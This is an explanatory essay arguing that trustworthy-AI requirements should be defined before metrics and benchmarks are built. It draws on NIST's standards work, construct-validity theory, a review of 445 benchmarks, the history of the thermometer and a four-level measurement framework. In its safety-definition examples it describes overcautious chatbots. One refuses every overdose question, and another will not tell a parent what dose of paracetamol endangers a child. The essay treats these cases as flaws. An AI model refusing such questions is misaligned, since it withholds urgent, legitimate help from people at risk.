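# Defining requirements before building metrics and benchmarks for trustworthy AI

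## What trustworthiness, requirements, metrics and standards are

Trustworthy AI is the usual name for AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. Governments, companies and standards bodies have been publishing principles for it since the late 2010s, and the principles now look much alike. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Responsible AI UK, 2025) found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, human oversight and robustness, but persistent difficulty putting them into practice.

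Part of the difficulty is that principles are too general to test directly. An engineer who reads that a system should be robust does not yet know what to build, and a tester does not yet know what to measure. One common answer is that people should first agree on what trustworthiness means, then write down what a system must do to have it, and only then choose metrics and build benchmarks. This claim needs evidence, since people have often worked in a different order.

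### From principle to standard

A bicycle helmet is simple enough to show how the main terms fit together.

| Term | Meaning | For a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad statement of what people value | A helmet should protect its wearer |
| Characteristic | One named component of trustworthiness, such as reliability, security or fairness | Absorbing a blow (staying on the head is another) |
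| Requirement | A statement of what a system must do, under which conditions and how well, precise enough for a test to settle | When a dummy head in a helmet drops from a set height onto a steel anvil, its peak deceleration must stay under a set limit, whether the helmet is hot, cold or wet |
| Metric | A rule that turns observations of a system into a number | Peak deceleration of the dummy head |
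| Pass mark | The value of the metric at which the requirement counts as met | The set limit |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of test items paired with a metric | The same list of drops for every helmet, scored by peak deceleration |
| Testbed | A controlled environment in which testers run a system under realistic conditions and watch it | A track where a dummy rider comes off a moving bicycle |
| Evaluation | The whole exercise of testing a system and drawing a conclusion | Choosing the helmets, running the tests and deciding whether the model is fit for sale |
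| Standard | A document that interested parties have agreed and a recognised body has approved, for common and repeated use | The text that fixes the drops and the limit for every maker who adopts it |

Well before a laboratory tests a helmet, other people have to make judgements about the test. Helmets can't be drop-tested on living riders, so whoever writes the requirement has to decide that a dummy head and a steel anvil are a fair substitute. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how much risk of injury is acceptable.

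Writers on AI use inconsistent terms for these steps. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, derives seven "key requirements" from ethical principles. *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, a 2021 discussion draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the same seven items, including transparency and accountability, as "principles". Strictly speaking, transparency is not a requirement, because no one can test whether a system is transparent until someone specifies what it should be transparent about and to whom.

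### Trust and trustworthiness, verification and validation

Trust is a person's attitude, and trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify it. A child may trust a helmet because it has a racing champion's name on it, and refuse to trust a dull one that would protect them better. Advertising can raise trust in a helmet without changing the helmet.

The difference matters to engineers because they can build only the properties of the system. At a March 2021 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University called trustworthiness a vague concept for engineering purposes. Saria wanted engineers to set aside people's subjective sense of trust and ask whether a system behaves as intended, and when it does not. Tad Hirsch of Northeastern University argued that trust arises from how people use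 a technical object and is not an attribute of the object itself. Hirsch's example was software that marks school essays. Its adopters tend to talk about accuracy and reliability, but trustworthiness matters most when someone disputes a mark, which calls into question the fairness of the teachers, the school board and the appeals process as well as the software's. I think the two positions are compatible for most such systems, provided that the "system" under test can include the people around the software.

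People also often confuse verification with validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, or written requirements, while validation checks whether it serves its intended use. A helmet that passes every drop test has passed verification. It still fails validation if the tests drop it straight down but riders mostly hit the road at an angle, or if it is so hot that riders leave it at home. The fault is then in the requirements, and more testing against them would not reveal it.

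Verification is harder for AI than for helmets. Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research, who treated trustworthiness at the same workshop as conformance to a set of specifications, pointed out that when a system is trained on data, nobody can describe the acceptable outputs for every possible input. Rajamani instead proposed a set of "hygiene conditions". These include robustness, meaning that a small change in the input should not cause a large change in the output, and fairness, meaning that the output should not depend on certain sensitive factors. Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University gave a reason to doubt that conformance is enough. Chouldechova studies tools that estimate the probability of an undesirable outcome. Such a tool can predict accurately yet lead to poor decisions, because a good decision depends on more than the prediction. This is a failure of validation that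 greater accuracy would not fix.

### How the question entered US policy

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* on 11 February 2019. The order focused mainly on economic growth, national security and American leadership in AI. One section gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 180 days to plan how federal agencies would help develop standards and tools for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, and trustworthy".

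The word "trustworthy" appears nowhere else in the order and is never defined there. The order defines only two terms, "open data" and "artificial intelligence", and it oddly defines the second as the full extent of federal investments in AI. (Since 29 September 2026, federal agencies have been under instructions to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead.) The order mentions the public's trust four times as something for the government to promote. Raising trust is a different job from building trustworthy systems, and the White House left NIST to work out what the latter involved.

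NIST is a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department that specialises in measurement. It asked for written comments and received 97, then held a workshop on 30 May with more than 400 participants, about half of them online. By its own account, NIST released a draft on 5 July. The final plan, NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), is dated 9 August, one day before the deadline.

The plan names nine areas in which AI needs standards: trustworthiness, safety, risk management, metrics, methods for testing performance and reporting the results, terminology and concepts, data and knowledge, networking, and the ways people interact with AI systems.

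NIST's plan lists guidance and requirements for accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security under trustworthiness, and a box a few pages earlier adds accountability. The standards are mostly voluntary ones that the private sector develops, and federal agencies contribute to them and use them. The plan includes criteria for how open and timely standards development should be.

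A one-page table then shows whether standards in each of the nine areas are "available", "being developed" or both. Eight areas are marked as both, and trustworthiness is marked only as "being developed". So in August 2019, some standards existed for AI metrics but none for trustworthiness.

The table is limited evidence because its marks mean rather little. "Available" meant only that some standards body had approved some standards in the area. "Being developed" could cover projects that nobody had yet started, though NIST added that work had recently begun in all nine areas. The table relies on what interested parties told NIST, and its categories overlap. Safety, for example, has its own row, with standards available, but is also a component of trustworthiness. NIST also described safety and risk management standards as still in their "formative stages", which is hard to reconcile with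 marking both as "available". In the same plan, NIST notes that several standards applicable to AI were first developed for other technologies, including standards for testing methodology and cybersecurity. Some of the available metrics standards may well have been of this kind. The table therefore shows that standards bodies had approved ways of measuring AI before they had approved any account of trustworthiness, but not that anyone had offered those measures as measures of trustworthiness.

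Better evidence on that point comes from another part of the plan. NIST wanted standards to have a set of supporting tools, of eight kinds:

- data sets in standard formats
- tools for representing knowledge and reasoning
- fully documented use cases
- testing methodologies
- metrics
- benchmarks, evaluations and challenge problems
- testbeds
- tools for accountability and auditing

Metrics appear in the plan both as a subject for standards and as a tool in their own right, and a metric can be widely used even if no standard covers it. NIST's examples include BLEU, a score from IBM Research for language tasks, and CLEVER, a score for the robustness of neural networks. Researchers could already use CLEVER to measure one part of what people mean by trustworthiness, although no standard defined trustworthiness as a whole. Anyone who used the score also accepted its designers' idea of robustness,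 whether or not they had examined it.

Measurement can sensibly come before standards when people agree on what they are measuring. For example, NIST had developed test methods and metrics for emergency response robots, and in 2019 a committee of ASTM International, a standards body, was turning those methods into standards. People can more easily agree on whether a robot can do a given physical task than on whether it is trustworthy.

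For the harder cases, which involve law, ethics and society, NIST described the order differently. Its plan states that "standards flow from principles" and that the first step toward a standard is broad consensus on a core set of principles. NIST pointed to those that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had recently adopted. Everyone agreed that ethical considerations must factor into AI standards, but NIST acknowledged that it was not clear how, or whether the science was yet good enough to write the provisions.

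### Tabassi's account

Elham Tabassi, then acting chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, did the most to explain the missing step in public. She was the contact for NIST's request for comments. After the plan came out, an interagency subcommittee chose her as the US government's AI standards coordinator, as NIST later told Congress.

Tabassi's earliest remark on the plan, quoted in *NIST issues plan for AI standards that includes testing related to cybersecurity* (Baksh, 2019), was that before evaluations could start, "we have to do enough research to come up with the metrics". She did not mention requirements in that sentence, but she did in a later talk to a NIST advisory board, probably in March 2021. *NIST artificial intelligence work aims to create taxonomy for establishing trust* (Inside Cybersecurity) reports her saying that "aspirational" principles need to be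 translated into technical requirements that are "clear, implementable and testable", and that these would define what constitutes trust. (In the stricter usage, they would define trustworthiness.) Opening the National Academies workshop that same month, she said NIST's goals included moving from general statements of ethical principles to specific engineering requirements, and creating a common vocabulary for discussing them across disciplines.

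Tabassi has since described this as the idea from the start. In TIME's *Elham Tabassi Associate Director of Emerging Technologies, NIST* (2023), she recalled that when NIST was setting up its trustworthy AI programme in 2018 and 2019, she presented a vision of going "from principles to practice". This later recollection fits the 2019 plan well enough, but the published remarks from the time give more space to metrics than to requirements.

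NIST's discussion draft of October 2021 describes the sequence most fully. Experts use their judgement to "flow down" principles into technical requirements, and systems engineers later translate the requirements into measures of performance. For technical attributes such as accuracy and robustness, the thresholds belong in the requirements. NIST also held that values such as fairness and accountability depend too much on context for anyone to measure them consistently across domains. If so, at least part of the work of getting from principles to metrics has to be redone for each use. Tabassi took a similar position at a panel in March 2023. According to Defense One's report, *'Major Technical Challenges' Hinder Path to Responsible AI, NIST Official Says* (2023), she wanted assessments of AI risk tailored to specific use cases and argued that any approach to trustworthiness should include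 a way to measure it.

Some of the researchers NIST consulted doubted that trustworthiness could be fully specified or measured. Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the 2021 workshop that technical specifications may not capture it adequately. He suggested borrowing from medicine, where patients trust doctors partly because there is a system for reporting errors and malpractice. Jeannette Wing, then at Columbia University, expected that many attributes of trustworthiness would be hard to capture in formal metrics, but thought researchers should produce metrics for as many as they could.

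The translation that Tabassi described was still largely manual in the mid-2020s. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) comes from requirements engineering, the discipline that studies how to draw out, write and check what a system must do. It argues that engineers still lacked concrete guidance on turning high-level technical, social and regulatory demands into structured specifications.

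## Why a definition has to come before a measurement

The order of work that Tabassi described, from principles to requirements to measures, rests on an argument that psychologists and philosophers developed long before anyone applied it to AI. In outline:

1. Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly.
2. Anyone who offers a metric for it is therefore claiming that a number stands for something else.
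3. Other people can check that claim only against a stated account of what the something else is.
4. So without a definition, nobody can show a trustworthiness score to be right or wrong.

The argument mostly works, but the third step is too strong as it stands, and several good objections start there.

### Testing the premises

Trustworthiness is harder to observe than a system's success or failure on a particular occasion, because it concerns what the system would do in situations that have not arisen yet and includes a judgement about how much failure is tolerable. Some of its components can be observed almost directly. For example, an operator can log how often a service is available. If availability were all that people meant by trustworthiness, the argument for defining it before measuring it would fail.

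Some people can also do without a definition of the concept. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) mentions an employer who gives workers a test with blocks and cares only whether the score predicts something that matters in the job. An insurer who wants to predict claims arising from a chatbot's mistakes can likewise check a score against the claims without defining trustworthiness. Construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the concept it is said to measure, becomes important when no such outcome is available or good enough. This is usually the case with trustworthiness, since people want to know whether to rely on a system before its failures are known.

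The second step depends on a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* draws between a reading and a result. A reading is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display. A result is a claim about the object, such as that its mass is 20 grams, give or take one. Inferring a result from a reading requires assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings. For example, "the chatbot refused 940 of 1,000 harmful requests" is a reading, while "the chatbot is safe" is a result and a much stronger claim.

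A developer can avoid the bolder statement by reporting only the 940 refusals. Cronbach and Meehl give a parallel example in which test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A psychologist who reports only the correlation has made no interpretation to dispute. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety is open to dispute, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. In AI, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Users care whether a system can do mathematics and care very little about its score on a particular set of problems.

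For the third step, Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists who both study aggressiveness. One means open assault on other people, while the other also counts repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Safety tests for chatbots can have the same problem. One tester takes safety to mean refusing to help people who intend harm, while another thinks it also includes answering people who will come to harm without an answer. A chatbot that refuses every question about drug overdoses looks excellent to the first tester and dangerous to the second, and neither can correct the other until both have defined safety. Branford and Kraft (2026) make the same point about AI in *The Benchmark Trap*, using a four-level framework from Wallach and colleagues. They say that someone must narrow a broad term such as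 "mathematical ability" to one clear definition for a given purpose before anyone can properly validate the test.

People can still make some checks without a definition, such as looking for wrongly labelled answers or testing whether rewording the questions changes the score. These checks catch faulty instruments, but it is less clear what they imply about the concept. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a very stable score may count for or against a test, depending on the theory of what it measures. High stability supports a test of a lasting trait but casts doubt on a test of passing moods.

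The third step needs a stated account definite enough for evidence to count against it, but the account need not be complete or read like a dictionary definition. Cronbach and Meehl ask for a nomological network, a set of statements about how a quality relates to other qualities and to things people can observe. They admit that psychologists "do not yet know precisely what anxiety is", but still think tests of anxiety can be validated. The economists Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, compare the process to narrowing a set of options, in which each expected relationship rules out some candidate measures but none settles the matter alone.

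### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

If the argument is right, missing or disputed definitions should cause problems in practice. The largest body of evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claims.

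The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. They found evidence for the validity of the benchmark in 53.4% of the papers. The bar for this was fairly low, since an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence.

To see how reliable the answers were, Bean and colleagues had second reviewers go through 46 of the papers. They report agreement as a kappa, which corrects for matches that happen by chance. If a question has *k* possible answers and two reviewers agree on a proportion *P* of papers, kappa is (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*). It is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by guessing at random, and 1 when they always agree. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate, but it was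 much lower on the questions behind the main findings.

| Question | Main finding | Reviewers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define the phenomenon? | 78.2% do | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of definitions are | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| Does the paper offer evidence of validity? | 53.4% do | 53.7% | 0.305 |
| All 30 questions (average) | | 68.1% | 0.524 |

Easy questions raise the average agreement. Reviewers rarely differed over whether a benchmark was publicly available (kappa 0.939), but their agreement on whether a paper contained a definition was barely better than chance. The 78.2% figure is therefore uncertain. The low agreement is also a small illustration of the argument being tested, because the reviewers were counting definitions but seem not to have shared a clear idea of what counts as one.

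The review also reports the figure for contested definitions inconsistently. The results section gives 47.8% as a share of the definitions, but the recommendations treat it as a share of all the benchmarks. The appendix gives different counts: 225 contested, 203 widely agreed and 27 with no definition, which add up to 455 instead of 445. Branford and Kraft conclude from the review that more than half of the benchmarks rest on a contested definition or on none. That share is about 59% using the percentages in the results section and about 55% using the counts in the appendix, so their conclusion holds either way, subject to the same doubts about the reviewers' agreement.

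None of this directly shows whether the definitions came before the measurements. A conference paper presents a finished benchmark, and researchers may have written the definition after collecting the questions and running the models. The reviewers recorded whether a paper included a definition, not when it was written. They also did not compare the validity of benchmarks with and without definitions, which would test much more directly whether definitions help.

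The review suggests that a definition alone is not enough, since many more papers gave a definition than gave evidence of validity. Reviewers also judged the claims in 435 papers to be consistent with the scope of the definition in use, a less noticed result that is awkward for critics of benchmarks. They agreed well on this question (kappa 0.854), but they found an explicit definition in only 348 papers. For some papers, they must have supplied a definition themselves, as any reader of a benchmark score must when the paper gives none.

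The review by Bean and colleagues did not focus on trustworthiness. Reasoning was the most common phenomenon, at 18.5% of the benchmarks, while alignment, which covers qualities such as harmlessness, made up 8.1%. Bean and colleagues note that what alignment benchmarks try to measure is often contested. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

GSM8K, one of the benchmarks in the review, shows how a definition helps. It is a set of school mathematics problems that its makers described as a test of basic arithmetic, useful for probing informal reasoning. This description let Bean and colleagues judge the two claims separately. They found GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but wanted more clarity when people extended the result to logical reasoning.

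### The case of the thermometer

People measured temperature long before they had a theory of what it is. If the definition had to come first, nobody could have built a thermometer, and without thermometers nobody would have had the data for the theory. This history, which the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang traces in *Inventing Temperature*, is probably the best objection to putting definitions first.

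Liquids expand in different ways, so thermometers filled with different liquids could disagree even when their makers marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, then divided the space between them evenly. Lecture notes from NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reproduce a comparison of three such thermometers from the book. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. To say which was right, a scientist needed to know which liquid expands evenly with temperature, but finding that out required a thermometer already known to be right. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes this circle, and adds that even Henri Victor Regnault, a leading experimentalist of the nineteenth century, never found an unquestionable starting point.

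Scientists got out of the circle by repeatedly correcting their measurements. They started from the sense of touch and built instruments that roughly agreed with it. The instruments were steadier than touch, so people began to use them to correct it. Steadier readings revealed regularities in nature, which helped scientists develop better theories and, with those, better instruments. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. In an episode of The HPS Podcast about the idea, inquirers start from an imperfect position and later correct it with the results of their own inquiry. On this view, people can't answer "What is temperature?" and "What counts as measuring it?" separately and have to work on both together. By analogy, researchers should build rough benchmarks for trustworthiness now and refine the concept as they go.

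The thermometer analogy is good but limited. Thermometer makers could start from judgements that hardly anyone disputed, such as that boiling water is hotter than ice. The counterpart for AI would be people's sense of which systems deserve to be relied on, but that is trust, not trustworthiness. Even without a definition, people would reject a metric that gave its top score to a chatbot that invents all its sources. But few cases are that clear among the systems a careful buyer would consider.

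Agreement between instruments is also weaker evidence in AI than it was in physics. The NYU notes describe a later episode in which critics attacked the potter Josiah Wedgwood's way of measuring furnace heat by the shrinkage of clay. In Chang's judgement, the critics' own methods were no better established than Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. But those methods worked on different principles, such as the expansion of air and the time a hot object takes to cool. Benchmarks for language models have more in common. When Kearns applied a standard statistical model to scores from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor behind them appeared to be a stand-in for model size, so benchmarks that agree may mostly be measuring size.

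Measurement has sometimes come before theory and sometimes after it. Thomas Kuhn, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, held that scientists usually accept a theory well before they can test it by measurement. Dalton's law about the proportions in which elements combine at first conflicted with some of the best measurements available, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming that the law was true. Even the early thermometer makers, who had no theory of temperature, chose two reference points, a liquid and a rule for dividing the scale in advance, so anyone who bought a thermometer could find out what its numbers meant. Their example shows that measurement can begin before a definition is correct and complete, but not that it can begin without an explicit definition.

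### When the procedure is the definition

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. All the existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. In 1927 he drew the general lesson that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Under this view, called operationalism, a length found with a ruler and a length found by timing a beam of light are, strictly speaking, two concepts with the same name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces the view's rise and fall.

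If Bridgman was right, neither the definition nor the measurement comes first, because choosing a measurement also defines the term. A developer could declare that "trustworthy" means a score above 90 on a named set of tests. Such a definition is appealing because it is precise and anyone with the tests can check whether a system meets it.

If "trustworthy" means only whatever a set of tests measures, nothing can show that the tests are bad. As the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, a method that defines its own concept is automatically valid. Two sets of tests could rank the same chatbots in opposite orders without contradicting each other, because each would measure a different quantity. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with an unmanageable number of concepts and no simple account to connect them. In practice, a hospital or bank that reads "trustworthy"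 will also assume it can rely on the system, whatever definition the small print gives.

Bridgman later conceded that his formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Psychologists kept a milder version, in which an operational definition states, partially and provisionally, what a researcher will count as evidence of the thing under study. When extending a concept to new territory, Bridgman would let two procedures share a name only if they gave the same numbers wherever both could be applied. Anyone who tests a chatbot on exam questions and then vouches for it in long conversations with customers should be able to show similar agreement between the exam results and its performance in those conversations, wherever the two can be compared.

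### Developing the test and the concept together

Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper does not entirely support the view that a definition has to come before a measurement, though advocates of that view often cite it. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "we do not first 'prove' the theory, and then validate the test, nor conversely." Researchers start with a vague concept and some observations they associate with it, and improve both.

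One of their examples is Alfred Binet's intelligence scale. People first valued it because children's scores tended to agree with their schoolteachers' opinions of them, and would have discarded it otherwise. By the 1950s, psychologists trusted the scale over the teachers. If a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would look for something that had distorted the teachers' judgement. In another example, an investigator tries out seven subtests of intelligence and finds that four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, correlate. The investigator concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a puzzle with blocks, explained entirely in mime, turns out to correlate with the same four, so the investigator has to think again, and would have had to revise any definition written on the first day.

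But Cronbach and Meehl require the network of statements around a concept to be explicit enough for others to accept or reject it. A researcher may respond to a bad result by changing the theory instead of the test, but that amounts to redefining the concept, and the new version must be tested on new data. Otherwise the researcher could redefine the concept to fit the existing results. The test and the concept develop together over a series of studies, but the concept must stay fixed within each study.

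Psychology's later record suggests that people easily use the freedom without meeting the conditions. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against such networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### If people will never agree

NIST's plan made broad consensus on principles the first step towards a standard, but there may never be such a consensus. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts with this problem "essentially contested". His paper *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) begins with an ordinary dispute over whether a picture is painted in oils. One side may insist that the paint is tempera, but both agree on what it would mean for the picture to be in oils, so they can settle the matter by examining the paint. With concepts such as art or social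 justice, people disagree about the proper use of the word itself, and more evidence does not end the argument.

Trustworthiness looks like a concept of this second kind. It is a term of praise, and it has several parts that people weigh differently. One person will accept a less accurate system for more privacy, another will not, and neither is wrong about the facts. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt think that concepts such as poverty and the quality of PhD programmes are too many-sided for a single number. They recommend a set of separate indicators, or different measures for different purposes.

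This is a serious objection to waiting for agreement, but a much weaker one to stating a definition, because people who disagree can still each say what they mean. They have more reason to do so than people who agree, since others can't assume what they mean. Cronbach and Meehl observe that someone who rejects a test's underlying theory cannot accept its validation either, and must validate the test again for their own purposes. A stated definition helps that person see whether they accept the theory. Bean and colleagues suggest that where there is no consensus, a benchmark's makers can at least say what does not count, for instance that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

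Leaving the definition unstated is not a neutral choice. Branford and Kraft describe how one benchmark for toxic language, together with the automatic scoring service it relies on, became the presumed standard for classifying toxicity despite its known limitations and biases.

When disagreement over a definition is permanent, scores based on rival definitions cannot be ranked together, however explicit those definitions are. A buyer who wants to know which system is the most trustworthy overall may therefore not get an answer.

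### Progress without a definition

Machine learning has advanced for decades using benchmarks, often with little prior discussion of what they measure. Kearns traces the usual method, the common task framework, to its adoption by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in the late 1980s. Entrants train their systems on one part of a dataset, and the organisers score them all on another part with the same metric. NIST's TREC evaluations of search systems work similarly. Dell and Rambachan credit the framework with organising much of the field's progress. Language models are an impressive example. Their developers did not have to define understanding first. They scored the models on how well they predicted the next word, found that larger models did steadily better, and got systems that could also summarise and draw inferences.

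Measurement can even reveal concepts that nobody had thought of. Dell and Rambachan describe how the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model to predict from photographs which defendants judges would detain before trial. Much of the signal in the photographs matched no known facial feature. Using their method, the researchers named two new features, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and both still predicted detention in data not used to discover them. Dell and Rambachan think it may be better to start with discovery than with definition when a construct is poorly understood and there is nothing credible to check it against.

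So people can improve systems and find patterns without agreeing on a concept. A rising score on a fixed test is good evidence of improvement on that test, which may be all an engineer needs to choose between two training methods. But someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs the score to predict performance outside the test, and scores on thinly defined benchmarks have failed to do this. Language models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, probably because they had been trained on the original problems. Kearns cites studies in which changing only the names in arithmetic problems changed the scores.

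Dell and Rambachan treat discovery as the first stage of measurement, followed by construct definition and then observation. After researchers name a pattern such as "well-groomed", they must still say precisely what counts as an instance before they can estimate how common it is or how much it matters.

### Fixed for one round

A definition only has to be explicit and stay fixed for one round of measurement, from choosing the test items to reporting the results. Whoever is measuring may revise it between rounds. It does not have to be complete, correct or accepted by other people.

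AI has made it more important to hold a definition fixed. Dell and Rambachan point out that a researcher can now ask a model to draft many plausible scoring guides for the same concept, each drawing the boundary in a slightly different place. A developer who could choose among a hundred such guides after seeing the scores would have a good chance of finding one that made its product look good.

Suppose a team testing chatbots defines safety as refusing to help people who intend harm. The highest-scoring chatbot will not tell a worried parent how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. The team is right to conclude that its definition was too narrow, and to add that a safe chatbot answers urgent questions from people at risk. But the team would be wrong to rescore the old answers and announce a new winner, because it has seen those answers and may have shaped the new definition around them.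 It has to write new questions and run the chatbots again. To find out whether chatbots have become safer since the first round, it also has to run the older versions on the new test.

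## Agreeing on a definition and keeping it stable

When people set out to define a concept, they usually start with a familiar word but different ideas of what it covers. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-level framework for getting from such a word to a number. Branford and Kraft used this framework, which adapts one that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001.

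### Four levels

The four levels run from the vague to the specific:

- background concept: all the meanings that people attach to a word
- systematised concept: an explicit definition, narrowed for a purpose, that states what to observe and how the observations combine
- measurement instruments: the procedures and materials that produce the numbers, such as instructions for annotators or a scoring rule
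- measurements: the numbers themselves

Wallach and colleagues use the example of chatbot output that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every idea of what it means to demean one. To narrow it, a team might pick particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The team might then follow the research literature and define demeaning text as text that has dehumanising or offensive associations, or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity.

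Two careful readers could still disagree about which sentences threaten someone's dignity, so Wallach and colleagues identify patterns that a reader can spot, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable whose value is the number of times the pattern occurs. The last step is to specify how to combine the indicators, which in this example are added together.

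Adding up the dehumanizing descriptions in a text gives each one equal weight, regardless of severity. A text that calls a group a disease scores the same as one that describes its members' manner as machine-like, and a long answer has more room to score badly than a short one. Some people may well object to this rule, and they can do so because it is written down.

The team decides how to do the counting only at this stage. Sociolinguists are good at recognising linguistic patterns, members of the groups may notice things outsiders miss, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training. Whoever does the counting needs guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot study to find ambiguities. The team also has to choose which outputs to examine. Wallach and colleagues place that choice outside the four levels because social scientists often start with a given set of data, but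 they note that AI evaluators seldom can.

Teams rarely settle on a definition in one pass. A pilot may show that annotators can't apply the definition, or that applying it costs too much, and the team then has to revise it. Such revisions are to be expected, given the history of the thermometer. The danger is that the team drops the parts that are expensive to observe and keeps the old name for what is left.

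Wallach and colleagues support their framework mainly with examples of what goes wrong without it. They do not test whether teams that follow its four levels build better instruments than teams that don't. Psychology has validated its own measures inconsistently, which is a reason not to expect too much from borrowing a social science method.

### Skipping the definition

A team can build a metric for "demeaning" chatbot answers without first defining the word. It might collect some answers, ask crowdworkers to rate how demeaning each one is from 1 to 5, and publish the average. The team has still chosen a meaning, but it is spread across the rating instructions, the choice of answers and the crowdworkers' own ideas.

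Suppose a colleague then notices that common slurs barely affect the score. If the team has a written definition, it can check whether slurs are among the indicators. If they are missing, the definition is too narrow, and if they are listed, the annotators or their guidelines are at fault. Wallach and colleagues call questions about the definition conceptual and questions about how it is applied operational. Without a written definition, the team can't tell whether to revise the concept or retrain the annotators.

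Skipping the definition also makes it harder for non-specialists to contribute. Every measure of an abstract concept includes some of its meanings and leaves out others. Wallach and colleagues point out that when those choices exist only inside a classifier or an aggregation formula, they are hard for anyone but machine learning specialists to discuss. A disability campaigner can readily identify a gap in a list of demeaning patterns, but would struggle to find the same gap in a trained classifier.

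The loss may show up only when someone wants to use the instrument elsewhere. Wallach and colleagues hold that an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another, so people have to check it again for each new context. If a definition states its purpose and setting, people can at least tell when the context is new.

### Who should take part

A hospital might want an AI assistant to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what needs doing next. The assistant would draft each letter from the patient's record, and a hospital doctor would correct and sign it. The hospital would want to know whether the assistant is reliable.

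For the background concept, the hospital should ask many different people what they mean by a reliable assistant, since asking takes little effort and doesn't commit the hospital to anything. A ward doctor may say that a reliable assistant doesn't make things up, a night nurse that it works at three in the morning, an engineer that it gives the same output for the same input, and a family doctor that it never leaves out a change of medicine.

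A smaller group needs the authority to choose between these meanings for the systematised concept. Wallach and colleagues want developers, policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities to be able to argue for the meanings they care about. In the hospital, the people most easily left out are the family doctors and the patients, who have no part in buying the assistant but bear the consequences of a bad summary. The group can end up including everyone's preferred meaning in the definition, so someone must be able to reject some of them. It helps to record which meanings the group rejected and why, because the next revision will probably start with them.

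The instruments require more specialised skills. Pharmacists can tell whether a draft gives the wrong dose, and engineers can build the tools for marking drafts. For the measurements, the hospital needs a statistician to select the records and, ideally, staff with no stake in the result to mark the drafts. Afterwards anyone, including patients, can judge whether the definition and the scores look reasonable. Wallach and colleagues call this face validity, and warn that it is subjective and needs to be supported by other evidence.

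### Four lists of characteristics

The hospital can start from existing lists, since governments and standards bodies have already divided trustworthiness into characteristics. The table below compares four of these lists: NIST's 2019 plan; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, voluntary guidance from January 2023; ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary from two international standards bodies; and the EU expert group's seven requirements of 2019. "Within" marks an idea that is part of a broader item in that document.

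| Idea | NIST plan (2019) | NIST framework 1.0 (2023) | ISO/IEC vocabulary (2022) | EU expert group (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | Within "valid and reliable" | Accuracy | Within "technical robustness and safety" |
| Reliability | Reliability | Valid and reliable | Reliability | Within "technical robustness and safety" |
| Robustness | – | Within "valid and reliable" | Robustness | Technical robustness and safety |
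| Safety | Safety | Safe | Safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Security and resilience | Security, resiliency | Secure and resilient | Security, resilience | Within "technical robustness and safety" |
| Explainability | Explainability | Explainable and interpretable | – | Within "transparency" |
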